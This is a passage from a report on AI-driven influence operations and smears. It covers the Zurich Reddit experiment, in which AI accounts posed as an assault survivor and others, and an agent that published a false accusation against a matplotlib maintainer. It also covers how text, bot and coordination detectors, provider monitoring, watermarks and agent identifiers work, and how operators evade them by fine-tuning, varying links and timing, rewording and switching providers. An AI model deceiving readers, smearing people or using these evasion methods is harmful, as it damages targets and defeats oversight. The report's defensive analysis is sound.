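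The AI accounts could also lie about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. About 43% claimed an identity for the writer, and 65% appealed to personal experience the writer didn't have. Honest human commenters can't invent a relevant life story for each argument, so comparing them with the AI accounts mixes skill in arguing with willingness to deceive. Including deception makes the comparison a more realistic test of what an influence operation could do.

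The experiment on Reddit users was also hard to defend because nobody had consented to the profiling or the deception, and the moderators learned of it only afterwards. The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's advice was not binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the principal investigator received a warning and that the university stood by its approval of the study.

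The researchers then decided not to publish, so the numbers are difficult to check. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. Those totals may include follow-up replies and posts that the team left out of its analysis, but without a full paper outsiders can't reconcile this rate with the higher ones.

### Several bots that agree

Critics of swarms fear that readers will mistake many accounts run by one operator for independent agreement. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The content of the arguments was the same regardless of the number of agents. When three agents disagreed with participants, the participants moved towards the agents' position by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With one agent, they moved away by an average of 0.16 points. Five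 agents did not move people further than three did.

Participants felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents, but did not find the arguments better informed. One participant felt like an outsider when told that "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree". A wish to fit in therefore seems to have swayed participants, who probably saw several AI agents with the same opinion as repetition.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested 127 people with three agents. Participants' opinions on factual questions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed them, and the differences were smaller on questions of value. Agreement among the agents may not fully explain the effect, because three opponents probably also made more arguments than one, and the number of claims predicted persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments. Some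 participants held their views more firmly when the agents sounded scripted or coordinated.

Research on whether robots influence people is mixed too. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews one experiment in which people did not conform to a group of robots and another in which they did. It also describes a study in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's preferences more than direct persuasion did. An operator could stage this kind of exchange between two fake accounts.

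Participants in both chat experiments knew that the agents were AI. A swarm's operators would hide this, so the swarm's effect could be larger than the experiments found, but that is an inference. Real users on a public platform might also disagree with the bots, and a single dissenting voice seemed to slow people down in Lee and Lee's experiment.

### What a false accusation does to a person

Lin's chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed the candidates' policies than their personalities. Character attacks may have more effect on an employer considering a job applicant, because the employer usually doesn't know the applicant, whereas those voters already knew the candidates.

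The most relevant experiments long predate AI agents. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981) showed students newspaper headlines about political candidates. Students thought worse of a candidate even when the headline was only a question about whether he had links to the Mafia, and for some candidates the question did nearly as much damage as a headline stating the link as fact. When the newspaper was less credible, direct accusations lost more of their effect than questions did. A safeguard designed to detect false statements could miss such questions.

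Corrections often help only partly. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people false scores on a test and then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance. Observers who had watched both the test and the explanation still tended to judge people's ability by the false scores. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found that immediately correcting a false negative claim about a politician largely persuaded readers that the claim was untrue, but they still thought less of the politician.

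These experiments used accusations written by people and measured impressions of strangers or politicians, mostly soon after the accusation. There is no obvious reason why the same words would do less harm if an agent had written them, unless readers knew this and discounted them. Many people will not see the correction to a false post, and the experiments suggest that even among those who read it, the target may recover only part of the reputation they lost.

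A small effect can matter more to one person than to an election. If an employer rates two applicants at 80 and 79 out of 100, and a smear lowers the first applicant's score by two points, the second gets the job. The same drop in a handful of voters' ratings of a candidate would not change the result of most elections.

The employer might also ask a chatbot. AI search tools repeated the new smear against James Talarico, but he was a Senate candidate, and one case can't show how often this happens. None of these studies tested whether a chatbot, or software that screens job applicants, would repeat an accusation against an unknown person. Researchers could test this fairly safely by publishing an invented, harmless claim about a consenting volunteer and asking several tools about that person.

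### Harm that needs no convinced reader

An attack can succeed even if nobody believes it, because the target, or others who see the attack, may stop speaking. In the Pew Research Center's *Online Harassment 2017*, a survey of 4,248 American adults, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing other people harassed, and 13% said they had stopped using an online service for that reason. These figures are self-reported, and nearly all the harassers were presumably human. The survey still measures an effect that the persuasion experiments would miss, since people can fall silent without changing their minds.

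Researchers have so far studied the effects of an AI agent's attack on a private person only in separate parts. They have shown that AI text can persuade attentive readers, that false accusations can outlast a correction, and that people report withdrawing after they see harassment. It is reasonable to infer from these results that an agent's smear would lead someone to lose a job or stop speaking out, but none of the experiments followed a real target to test this. The closest thing to direct evidence of silencing in the documented campaigns is the Chinese police unit's own unverified claim.

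It would be indefensible to smear people to measure the damage, but researchers could follow people whom agents or fake accounts have already attacked. They could compare these people's work, health and public activity over the next year with those of similar people who were not attacked. The study would need to include targets who never complained publicly, because otherwise it would miss the people whom the attacks had silenced most effectively.

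## How well detection works

If the target of an attack stays silent, someone else has to detect it. Investigators can check whether a machine wrote a text, whether software runs an account, whether several accounts are working together, and what people ask an AI company's models to do. Searching for coordinated accounts has the best record, mainly against careless operators who run many accounts. None of these methods is much use against a single agent that attacks someone on a blog it runs openly.

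### Classifying text as machine-written

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors measure this by running a text through a language model and scoring how likely each word was. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested both types on the sort of posts an influence campaign might use. They took 11,000 human tweets on eleven divisive subjects, including abortion and Brexit, posted before March 2022 so that few if any would be AI-written. They had models from OpenAI and Meta write 505,159 posts on the same subjects. Each automated test used equal numbers of human and AI posts, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

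| Who or what judged the posts | Accuracy on ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy on GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples, in this case 2,000 ordinary tweets. It cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. Posts from GPT-4o without fine-tuning were recognisable by their length and excessive emojis, and fine-tuning removed most of these differences.

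Even the 71.6% figure is optimistic, because the classifier was trained on posts from the same model it was meant to detect, and a real operator would keep that model private. Training the classifier on posts from a closely related model instead cut accuracy for a small Llama model from 86% to 78%. No ready-made detector scored above 61% against any fine-tuned model.

The models date from 2024 and all the posts were in English, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer models or other languages. Dawkins and colleagues did not try to fool the detectors beyond imitating the style of tweets, and a determined operator might evade them more often. However, longer texts are easier to classify, and the 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh would have given a detector far more to work with than a tweet.

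Knowing that a machine wrote something is also of limited use. Many honest people use AI to write in a language they don't know well, and Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often than others. A detector would also miss a paid human troll. In Shambaugh's case, a detector could have supported the view that an agent wrote the post, but the agent already identified itself as an AI, and no text detector can show whether its operator ordered the attack.

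### Classifying single accounts as automated

Besides text, account classifiers may use the profile, how often and at what hours the account posts, whom it follows and the order of its actions. A simple bot tends to repeat a short sequence of actions, while a person's behaviour is more varied.

Agents make these differences smaller. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) found that language models could improve bot detection on two standard sets of Twitter accounts. But they could also rewrite a bot's posts and change its connections so that it escaped detection, especially by older classifiers. The researchers could not test newer bots because X had ended its access programme for academics. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) described bots that adapt both their wording and their behaviour, so a classifier trained on one generation of bots soon goes out of date.

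Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks inflate scores because their human accounts are a random sample. Most people post rarely, so a classifier can do well by labelling every very active account a bot. The paper proposes comparing bots with genuine users who post as often. It also recommends training on data from past elections and testing on current discussions, or training on X and testing on Mastodon. Detectors often fail such tests as bot personas change.

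Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags when agents are rare. Suppose agents run 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95% of the agent accounts and 1% of all the others. It therefore flags 950 agent accounts and 9,990 other accounts, so agents run fewer than 9% of the accounts it flags.

The table applies the same detector to platforms with different numbers of agents.

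| Accounts run by agents, out of 1,000,000 | Agents flagged | Other accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

The top row represents a benchmark with equal numbers of bots and people, where the detector looks nearly perfect. In the bottom row, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct.

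A second check could help. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were independent, about 900 agents and 100 other accounts would be flagged by both, so 90% of those shared flags would be correct. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. For example, both could flag a retired activist who posts all day.

How much the false flags matter depends on what the platform does next. Banning every flagged account in the bottom row would remove more than ten non-agent accounts for each agent. Having staff spend five minutes reviewing each one would take over 900 hours. Asking each account to confirm a phone number would only annoy most genuine users, but it would also stop fewer agents. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that retraining a detector on accounts it has flagged can reinforce its mistakes and suppress legitimate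 minority voices.

### Finding accounts that work together

Investigators detect coordination by checking whether accounts resemble one another more than the accounts of unconnected people would. They treat each account as a point in a network and join two points when the accounts share many of the same links, post similar text or act at the same times. They then look for dense clusters.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how much two accounts' sharing overlaps. If two accounts each share five links and have three in common, their similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Investigators usually give rare links more weight, because thousands of unconnected people may share the same big news story. Orlando and colleagues used a similar measure to see how much their simulated campaign agents re-shared the same posts.

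Some pairs of accounts will look similar by chance. Suppose 10,000 accounts each share 5 of 1,000 links at random. The chance that any two given accounts share three or more of the same links is only about 6 in 10 million, but there are nearly 50 million pairs, so about 30 of them will. An investigator who treated every such pair as coordinated would wrongly flag about 60 accounts.

Looking for clusters avoids most of these mistakes, because the chance pairs would be scattered across the network, usually with no account in more than one of them. If an operator adds 20 accounts that each share 5 links from a list of 10, about 95 of the 190 possible pairs among them will have at least three links in common. So many connections among 20 accounts would be easy to spot. Requiring four shared links would eliminate nearly all the chance pairs, but would also leave only about 20 of the operator's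 95 connected pairs.

By the same arithmetic, variety weakens the signal. If the 20 accounts drew on 50 links instead of 10, only about one of their pairs would have three links in common, and it would be lost among the 30 pairs that match by chance. Varying the wording and timing of posts has much the same effect, and agents can do both, since a language model can express one message in hundreds of ways and agents don't need to post at the same moment.

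Detection is also harder because real people don't choose links at random. Supporters of one party follow the same journalists and share the same articles, often within minutes of each other. The right comparison for a suspected campaign is therefore a group of genuine enthusiasts, who can also look quite coordinated.

Simple rules can still catch careless operators. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes a search for puppet accounts in an online society of AI agents. The rules flagged an account if, for example, it posted three times in a row less than a second apart, published nearly identical texts, or joined more than ten others in posting to one thread within five seconds. They flagged 115,232 of 174,458 accounts, and a manual check of 200 of them found 94% were puppets.

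That precision is good, partly because puppets were so common there, but an error rate of 6% would still mean about 6,900 wrongly flagged accounts. The manual check covered only flagged accounts, so it cannot show how many puppets the rules missed. Rapid posting accounted for 98,504 flags, repeated text for 80,960 and synchronised posting for only 27. An agent that wrote two original posts a day would probably not have triggered any of these rules.

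Newer fake accounts may also avoid forming a dense cluster. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that looks for fake accounts. Cyabra found that older bots mostly interacted with each other, while newer ones commented under posts by journalists and influencers and built connections with real users. It classed 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing a Russian drone incursion into Poland as inauthentic. Cyabra's analysis is weaker evidence than a test with known fakes, because analysts had to judge which profiles were fake.

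### The signals that remain

Other traces are harder to vary. Anthropic found that the French advertising agency registered the domains for its roughly 70 fake news sites within ten weeks and hosted them all behind a single deployment. Most of the network's 250 or more commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025. If ordinary commenters had opened their accounts evenly over ten years, only about four in 250 would date from any given two months.

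An operator can weaken the evidence from creation dates by buying older accounts, and the dormant accounts Meta found in Pakistan suggest that suppliers are preparing to sell such accounts. But buying many accounts from the same seller can create new links between them.

A shared goal is the hardest thing for a campaign to hide, because the campaign has to promote something. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the campaign agents all had to promote the same candidate and hashtag, even when they did not know who their allies were. An investigator could have searched for accounts that kept promoting both, without seeing any messages between the accounts. But members of a genuine political movement also promote the same things, so a shared goal alone isn't enough to tell a movement from a campaign run by one person.

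Evidence about infrastructure, such as payment records, can help distinguish coordinated accounts from independent ones, and platforms hold most of it. An outside researcher may see 20 accounts praising the same candidate, while the platform can see that one person pays for their adverts. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on public behaviour, which agents can vary most easily.

### Meta's claim and the evidence from planted accounts

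In its August 2026 report, Meta concluded that behavioural detection still works against influence operations that use AI. As evidence, it said it had used behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which are hard to disguise completely, to identify the networks it removed.

This shows that behavioural detection can catch some operations that use AI, but not what share of them it catches. The twelve networks in the report would look the same whether Meta missed another twelve, and so caught half, or missed 120, and so caught about 9%.

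An older Meta statistic has a similar flaw. According to openparliament.ca, the company told Canada's Parliament that it had found over 99% of the fake accounts it disabled that year before any user reported them. This figure excludes accounts that nobody found, and it would also be high if user reports rarely led to a removal.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting or buying fake accounts, because they then know which accounts a platform should find. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran such a test between September and November 2025. They published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered these purchases and later checked how many were still on the platforms.

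| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the source gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This average weights each platform equally, regardless of how many of the accounts it had. Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place.

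The researchers then reported a sample of the surviving accounts. Five days later, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of those reported, the highest share of any platform, and X had removed 2.5%. This makes Meta's 99% look less impressive, because a company that acts on few user reports will find most of the accounts it removes by other means.

After the researchers gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the others. TikTok could evidently recognise the activity once someone pointed it out, so the weakness seems to be in its routine searches.

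These results count against Meta's claim but don't refute it, because the accounts were mostly cheap spam bots promoting non-political posts, whereas Meta's specialist investigators concentrate on covert political networks. Still, such bots ought to be easier to recognise than careful agents, and most of the bots on Meta's platforms survived for five weeks. Facebook did better at blocking new accounts, immediately suspending those the researchers' software created. Instagram made automated sign-up harder but did not prevent it.

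The researchers also built an automated system that wrote posts with GPT-4o, made pictures and videos, and published them without anyone approving each item. It worked on every platform in the test. The system followed a fixed workflow with pre-written prompts, so it was scripted in the terms used for real campaigns. The test therefore didn't cover whether platforms could recognise an agent that adapts. In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), bots that used GPT-4 had already logged in and posted on all eight platforms tested.

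The closest thing to an audit with real agents is a study of X's recommendations. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) planned to run 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each with a political persona. A language model decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Verification failures at sign-up stopped 294 accounts, about 26%. Of the 826 that went into use, only 2.3% were active for three days or less. The typical account was active for 12 days of the 24-day experiment.

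Sign-up checks therefore stopped more accounts than X seems to have caught in the first few days afterwards. But Morosini and colleagues do not report how many accounts X suspended, and an account could become inactive for other reasons. Their agents also never posted anything, so they gave X less to detect than a propaganda campaign would, and did less harm if X missed them.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit also tested, unintentionally, whether the forum's moderators could detect AI-written comments. They learned of the experiment only after about four months of these comments. The moderators are volunteers who can read the comments but cannot see the technical records that a platform's own investigators use.

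Meta is probably right that behaviour is a better guide than text, but it has not shown that its methods catch most operations. It could provide better evidence by letting outside researchers run a small, harmless network of adaptive agents, then publishing how many of the accounts it found and how quickly. Meta describes defenders' advantage as "likely not indefinite".

### Monitoring by AI companies

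An AI company can look for influence operations in the requests people send to its models. Anthropic trains its systems to recognise signs of campaign planning, target selection and deceptive writing. Its investigators follow up, ban the accounts involved and use what they learn to build new automated checks.

Varied wording is less of an obstacle for the AI company, which can see instructions that readers cannot. Those instructions may stay the same even when every post is different. Anthropic found operators who had reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The Bangladeshi fake-news program requested the same numbers of headlines, stories and image prompts each time.

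Operators can make such patterns harder to detect by spreading the work across accounts. The Bangladeshi operator had 29 Claude accounts for about 100 batches, or only three or four batches per account if divided evenly. Examining one account at a time might reveal little, but comparing accounts could reveal the repeated format, so provider monitoring also depends partly on detecting coordination.

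Anthropic also has to distinguish propaganda from ordinary marketing. It reports that the operator in Kenya used the same template for political tweets and for retail brands. In both cases Claude wrote promotional posts that looked like spontaneous public comments. The form of the request therefore did not reliably show whether its purpose was political, and a filter strict enough to block all such requests would also block a lot of legitimate advertising work.

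Nobody outside the companies can measure how well this monitoring works. Anthropic's count of nine influence operations, like Meta's count of networks, includes only those that somebody found. At least one of the nine investigations began with a tip from an outside group, All Eyes on Wagner. The tip suggests that cooperation helps and that internal monitoring can miss operations others have noticed. A company could estimate its miss rate by having staff run mock campaigns without warning the monitoring team.

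Even perfect monitoring by Anthropic would cover only its own models, and people it bans may return. The company expects the people behind the Bangladeshi operation to try to open new accounts, and has built checks to recognise them if they do.

### Why one agent with one blog is so hard to catch

If an agent like MJ Rathbun publishes a false accusation on a blog openly labelled as AI-run, a text detector could correctly identify the post as machine-written, and an account classifier could correctly identify the account as automated. Readers could already learn both facts from the label.

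Coordination detection looks for similarities between accounts and for clusters of websites with the same host or creation date, so it has nothing to compare when a shaming post involves only one account and one website. There is also no false identity to expose. Meta enforces its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour by looking at deceptive conduct, but here the harm lies entirely in what the post says about someone.

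Detecting the harm requires checking facts. In Shambaugh's case, a reviewer would have had to know that matplotlib had reserved the task for beginners. Software that looks for insults might catch "insecurity, plain and simple", but it would miss a politely worded falsehood, which could do more damage.

The AI company has a better chance of detecting targeted shaming because it may see the agent lose an argument, search for the other person's history and write an accusation, all in one session. But a journalist's research assistant might do much the same for good reasons. MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between providers, so each may have seen only part of the sequence.

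The victim of a shaming post is often the person most likely to notice it. Shambaugh found out quickly because the agent linked to its post in a discussion he was following. Otherwise, he might have learned of it only when a colleague or an employer mentioned it. A search alert for one's own name is a crude form of detection and works badly for people with common names, but it does search for posts that name the victim. Content labels and agent identifiers could help show where such a post came from, but not whether its accusation was true.

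## Tracing an agent to its operator

Identifying who is behind a false post about someone can require four separate findings: that a machine wrote the post, that an agent published it, that a particular person or company runs the agent, and that somebody commissioned the work. Evidence for one often does not establish the others.

| Finding | Evidence that can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
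| A machine wrote the content | A watermark, a text detector, or matching text in a provider's logs | Whether a person posted it |
| An agent posted it | The agent's own logs, steady activity day and night, or a signed web request | Whose agent it is, and what they told it to do |
| A particular person or company runs the agent | Hosting, payment and account records, or an admission that investigators can check | Whether they were working for someone else |
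| A particular client commissioned the work | Contracts, payments, instructions, or reports addressed to the client | How much the client knew about the methods |

Investigators don't have to establish these in order. Anthropic linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and its evidence included an instruction file that named senior officials as the intended recipients. But the company describes the person at the keyboard only as "a single actor". In the matplotlib case, the agent identified itself as an AI and someone anonymously admitted to running it, but the public still doesn't know who.

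### How investigators state their confidence

Anthropic states its confidence in words, not percentages. It had high confidence in the link to Emirati officials. In another case, a Chinese operation tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit informants. Anthropic had low confidence that the user was a contractor for China's state security service rather than part of the service itself. The low confidence applied only to that distinction, because Anthropic described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without any such qualification.

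Doubts also build up along a chain of evidence. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that an agency runs an account and, if it does, 60% sure that a certain client paid the agency for the posts. They should then be only 54% sure that this client paid this agency for them.

### Linking accounts to people

The fake news sites run by LKM Company, the French advertising agency, shared a hosting deployment that tied them to a single operator account. Anthropic traced the operation to the company but could not confirm which customers had paid, and it found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

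An account also comes with an email address, a phone number, a payment method and the IP addresses of whoever uses it. Operators can fake or hide all of these, but they often reveal who they are in other ways. The Iranian propaganda staff hid their locations, but their documents had their institutions' branding in the footers. Anthropic checked the people involved against public sources. For one of the three institutions, it also used technical data from the account to link the work to a director-level official.

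Such disclosures need checking, because an operator could name a rival's institution to mislead investigators. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but it would not show who they were.

Outside tips can supply some of the missing information, as they did in the Central African case. But OpenAI's tip about Kenya led Anthropic only to an account, and Anthropic still does not know who was behind it.

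Investigators used to treat an attacker's skill as a clue too, because some attacks seemed to need a state's resources. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable clue in hacking cases, since one person with AI agents can now do work that once took a team.

A private individual can get little of this evidence. They can compare writing styles or look up who registered a website, if the registration is public, but companies hold the payment records and internet addresses.

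### Where the trail breaks

An operator who switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, leaves part of the record with each one. A victim might need records from several companies to reconstruct the attack.

When access is resold, the account a provider sees may not belong to the person using it. Anthropic describes services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then pass other people's requests through them. Some use stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. In one hacking case, an attacker used a victim company's stolen key for about three weeks, so the payment record would have led to that company instead of the attacker.

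One account can also carry several organisations' traffic. Some accounts that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba also passed on requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Even the operator may not know which model wrote a post. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic also found criminals who sold discounted access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model. If an operator honestly told a victim that Kimi had written a smear, the victim could therefore ask the wrong company for the logs.

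Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale, and bans accounts that don't comply. This makes its records more reliable, but an operator can switch to a less strict provider, or run an open-weight model and leave no provider with logs. Even then, the accounts, the website's host and the operator's own computer can still hold evidence.

Hired firms mostly hide the client. Meta traced one network to individuals in Israel but named no customers. In one Russian case, a fake research centre recruited staff in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for, so even a full confession might not have identified the client.

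### Watermarks and signed content records

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds as the model writes. In one well-known design, the provider uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half differently before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words.

Ordinary text would contain about 50% favoured words. Suppose the watermark raises this to 70%. A 200-word message would then have about 140 favoured words, and fewer than one in a million ordinary texts of that length would have at least that many. A 30-word post would have about 21, and roughly one in 47 ordinary posts of that length would have at least that many. A platform that checked short posts this way would falsely accuse the authors of about 21,000 of every million ordinary posts.

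Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024. The main weakness of watermarks is that an operator can weaken or remove them by having a second model reword the text. People who run open-weight models can leave the watermark out.

C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, works mainly for images, video and audio. The camera or program that makes or edits a file attaches a digitally signed record of what it did. If someone later alters the file, the signature no longer matches. OpenAI began attaching these records to generated images in 2024, and legal duties to label AI content may make them more common.

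A screenshot of a file doesn't carry over its provenance record, and some sites strip the record when the file is uploaded, so a file without one could be genuine or fake. The record may also name only the program that made the file, not the person who used it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists watermarks and provenance records among the measures that often fall short on robustness, inclusiveness or privacy.

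C2PA would probably help the victim of a doctored photograph more than the victim of a false blog post, because a signed original can help to show that someone altered a picture, but a written accusation has no original to compare it with.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier would be attached to the agent itself, regardless of what it publishes. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as a registration number identifies one particular Boeing 747. A model's name would not identify the agent that posted an accusation, because thousands of agents may run on the same model.

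*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user, developers and deployer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A platform can issue local identifiers by itself, but connecting an agent's comments on GitHub with its posts on a separate blog would require a global one.

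*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype register for AI systems that contribute to scientific work. Each system gets a permanent number and a public profile, and its record should name the underlying model, its version and the human operator. If MJ Rathbun had been accurately registered, Shambaugh could have contacted the agent's operator on the first day. The register's reliability depends on how well it checks the names people enter. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that people could also steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

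### Signed web requests

The most developed form of agent identification comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. At present, a bot often identifies itself to a website with a line of text that any other bot can copy. The group's draft standard, which Meunier and Major (2026) set out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, replaces this with a signature:

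1. The agent's provider creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request to a website with the private key and includes the web address in the request.
3. The website fetches the published key and checks that it matches the signature.

If the signature matches the address, someone with the private key for that address signed the request. The website can then recognise later requests from the same sender and limit or block them.

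Companies have started to use the system. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website, OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel can check them. The IETF group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, set April 2026 as the date for submitting the standard's authentication method for approval, but the method was still a working draft in September.

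The main weakness for attribution is that a valid signature does not reveal who operates the agent. Meunier and Major add that an agent can abandon its web address and set up another. They designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

The signature may not cover the text that the agent posted. It must cover the name of the website and the address of the key. An agent can also sign a digest, a short code calculated from the text, but the draft does not require this. Without a digest, anyone who obtained a signed request could reuse the signature on the same website with different text until it expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Such a signature is therefore poor evidence that an agent made a particular accusation. The website would also need to keep the signature as evidence, because readers never see it.

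The charter excludes identifying the person who uses an agent. It also excludes interfaces not meant for human readers, such as APIs, which is a significant gap because software often posts to sites like GitHub and X through an API.

### The American work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST, the US standards agency, that would link agents to specific users and record what the agents do. The project would start with agents used inside companies and leave out those from untrusted outside sources. An employer could use the results to find out which employee's agent had sent an email, but Shambaugh could not have used them to identify a stranger's agent.

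The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session in November. In a later post, NIST argued that existing standards for delegating access already offer a starting point. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it a "potential" project and invites comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current name for AI.)

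### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could also ask users to prove they are human, instead of relying on agents to identify themselves. Adler and colleagues propose "personhood credentials", which a government or another trusted body would issue after a check with an offline part, such as an in-person visit or a physical document. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential.

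The holder could then use a different pseudonym on each website. In a typical design, software on the holder's phone calculates the pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the website's name. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. The pseudonym for a given website is always the same, so the holder can't open a second verified account there with that credential. Two websites could not link the holder's pseudonyms, even if they compared records with each other and the issuer.

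These credentials would not identify an operator, because they are designed to prevent tracing. They would help mainly by limiting the number of accounts. IntelEye, the Israeli company that bought 10,000 social media accounts, would have needed credentials from thousands of people to verify them all. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each (an invented price), 1,000 verified accounts would cost $20,000.

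An attacker who needs only one account could open it with their own credential and let an agent post. The credential proves that a person obtained the account but doesn't show whether a person wrote the posts. It could still help a platform keep a banned attacker out, since a new account would have the same pseudonym.

Adler and colleagues mention British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant existing system, but in 2024 they were still calling for governments and companies to develop and test the idea. The idea depends on careful issuers and unbreakable cryptography. Schroeder and colleagues describe further problems with proving that a user is human: some people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and an operator can hijack a real person's account.

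### Pooling the evidence

When evidence about an operator is split among several companies, sharing data can connect it. Anthropic published the deployment identifier behind LKM's sites, along with a sample of the sites and their X accounts. A host or platform can search its own records for the same details and may find the customer's name or further accounts. But operators can also read published lists and move to new infrastructure.

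Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups and non-governmental organisations that would collect evidence on influence operations in a standard form and help others respond faster. This would make cases easier to compare, because at present one company may count accounts while another counts articles, and they may apply the Breakout Scale differently. The observatory remains a proposal. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the October 2026 paper on Africa, recommends regional systems for monitoring influence operations.

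An observatory's main weakness would be limited access to data. Unless a law or agreement gave it more, it would have only what companies chose to share, and platforms have little reason to publicise their failures. A faulty attribution could also spread if several organisations repeated it and readers took the repetition for independent confirmation. The observatory's value to private individuals would depend largely on whether it accepted small cases, since a smear that only one employer read might look too minor to record.

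### Whether hostile operators would simply opt out

The main objection to all these measures is that only honest operators will comply. The IETF's standard is not meant to solve this problem, because its charter excludes methods for distinguishing non-participating bots from people.

The usual reply is that platforms can restrict agents that don't identify themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that services which deal only with agents could require an identifier before any interaction, but acknowledges that this is harder for services that people also use. On a social network, an agent that doesn't identify itself looks like a human user, who has no agent identifier either. The platform then has to either detect the agent, which is error-prone, or ask all users to prove that they are human.

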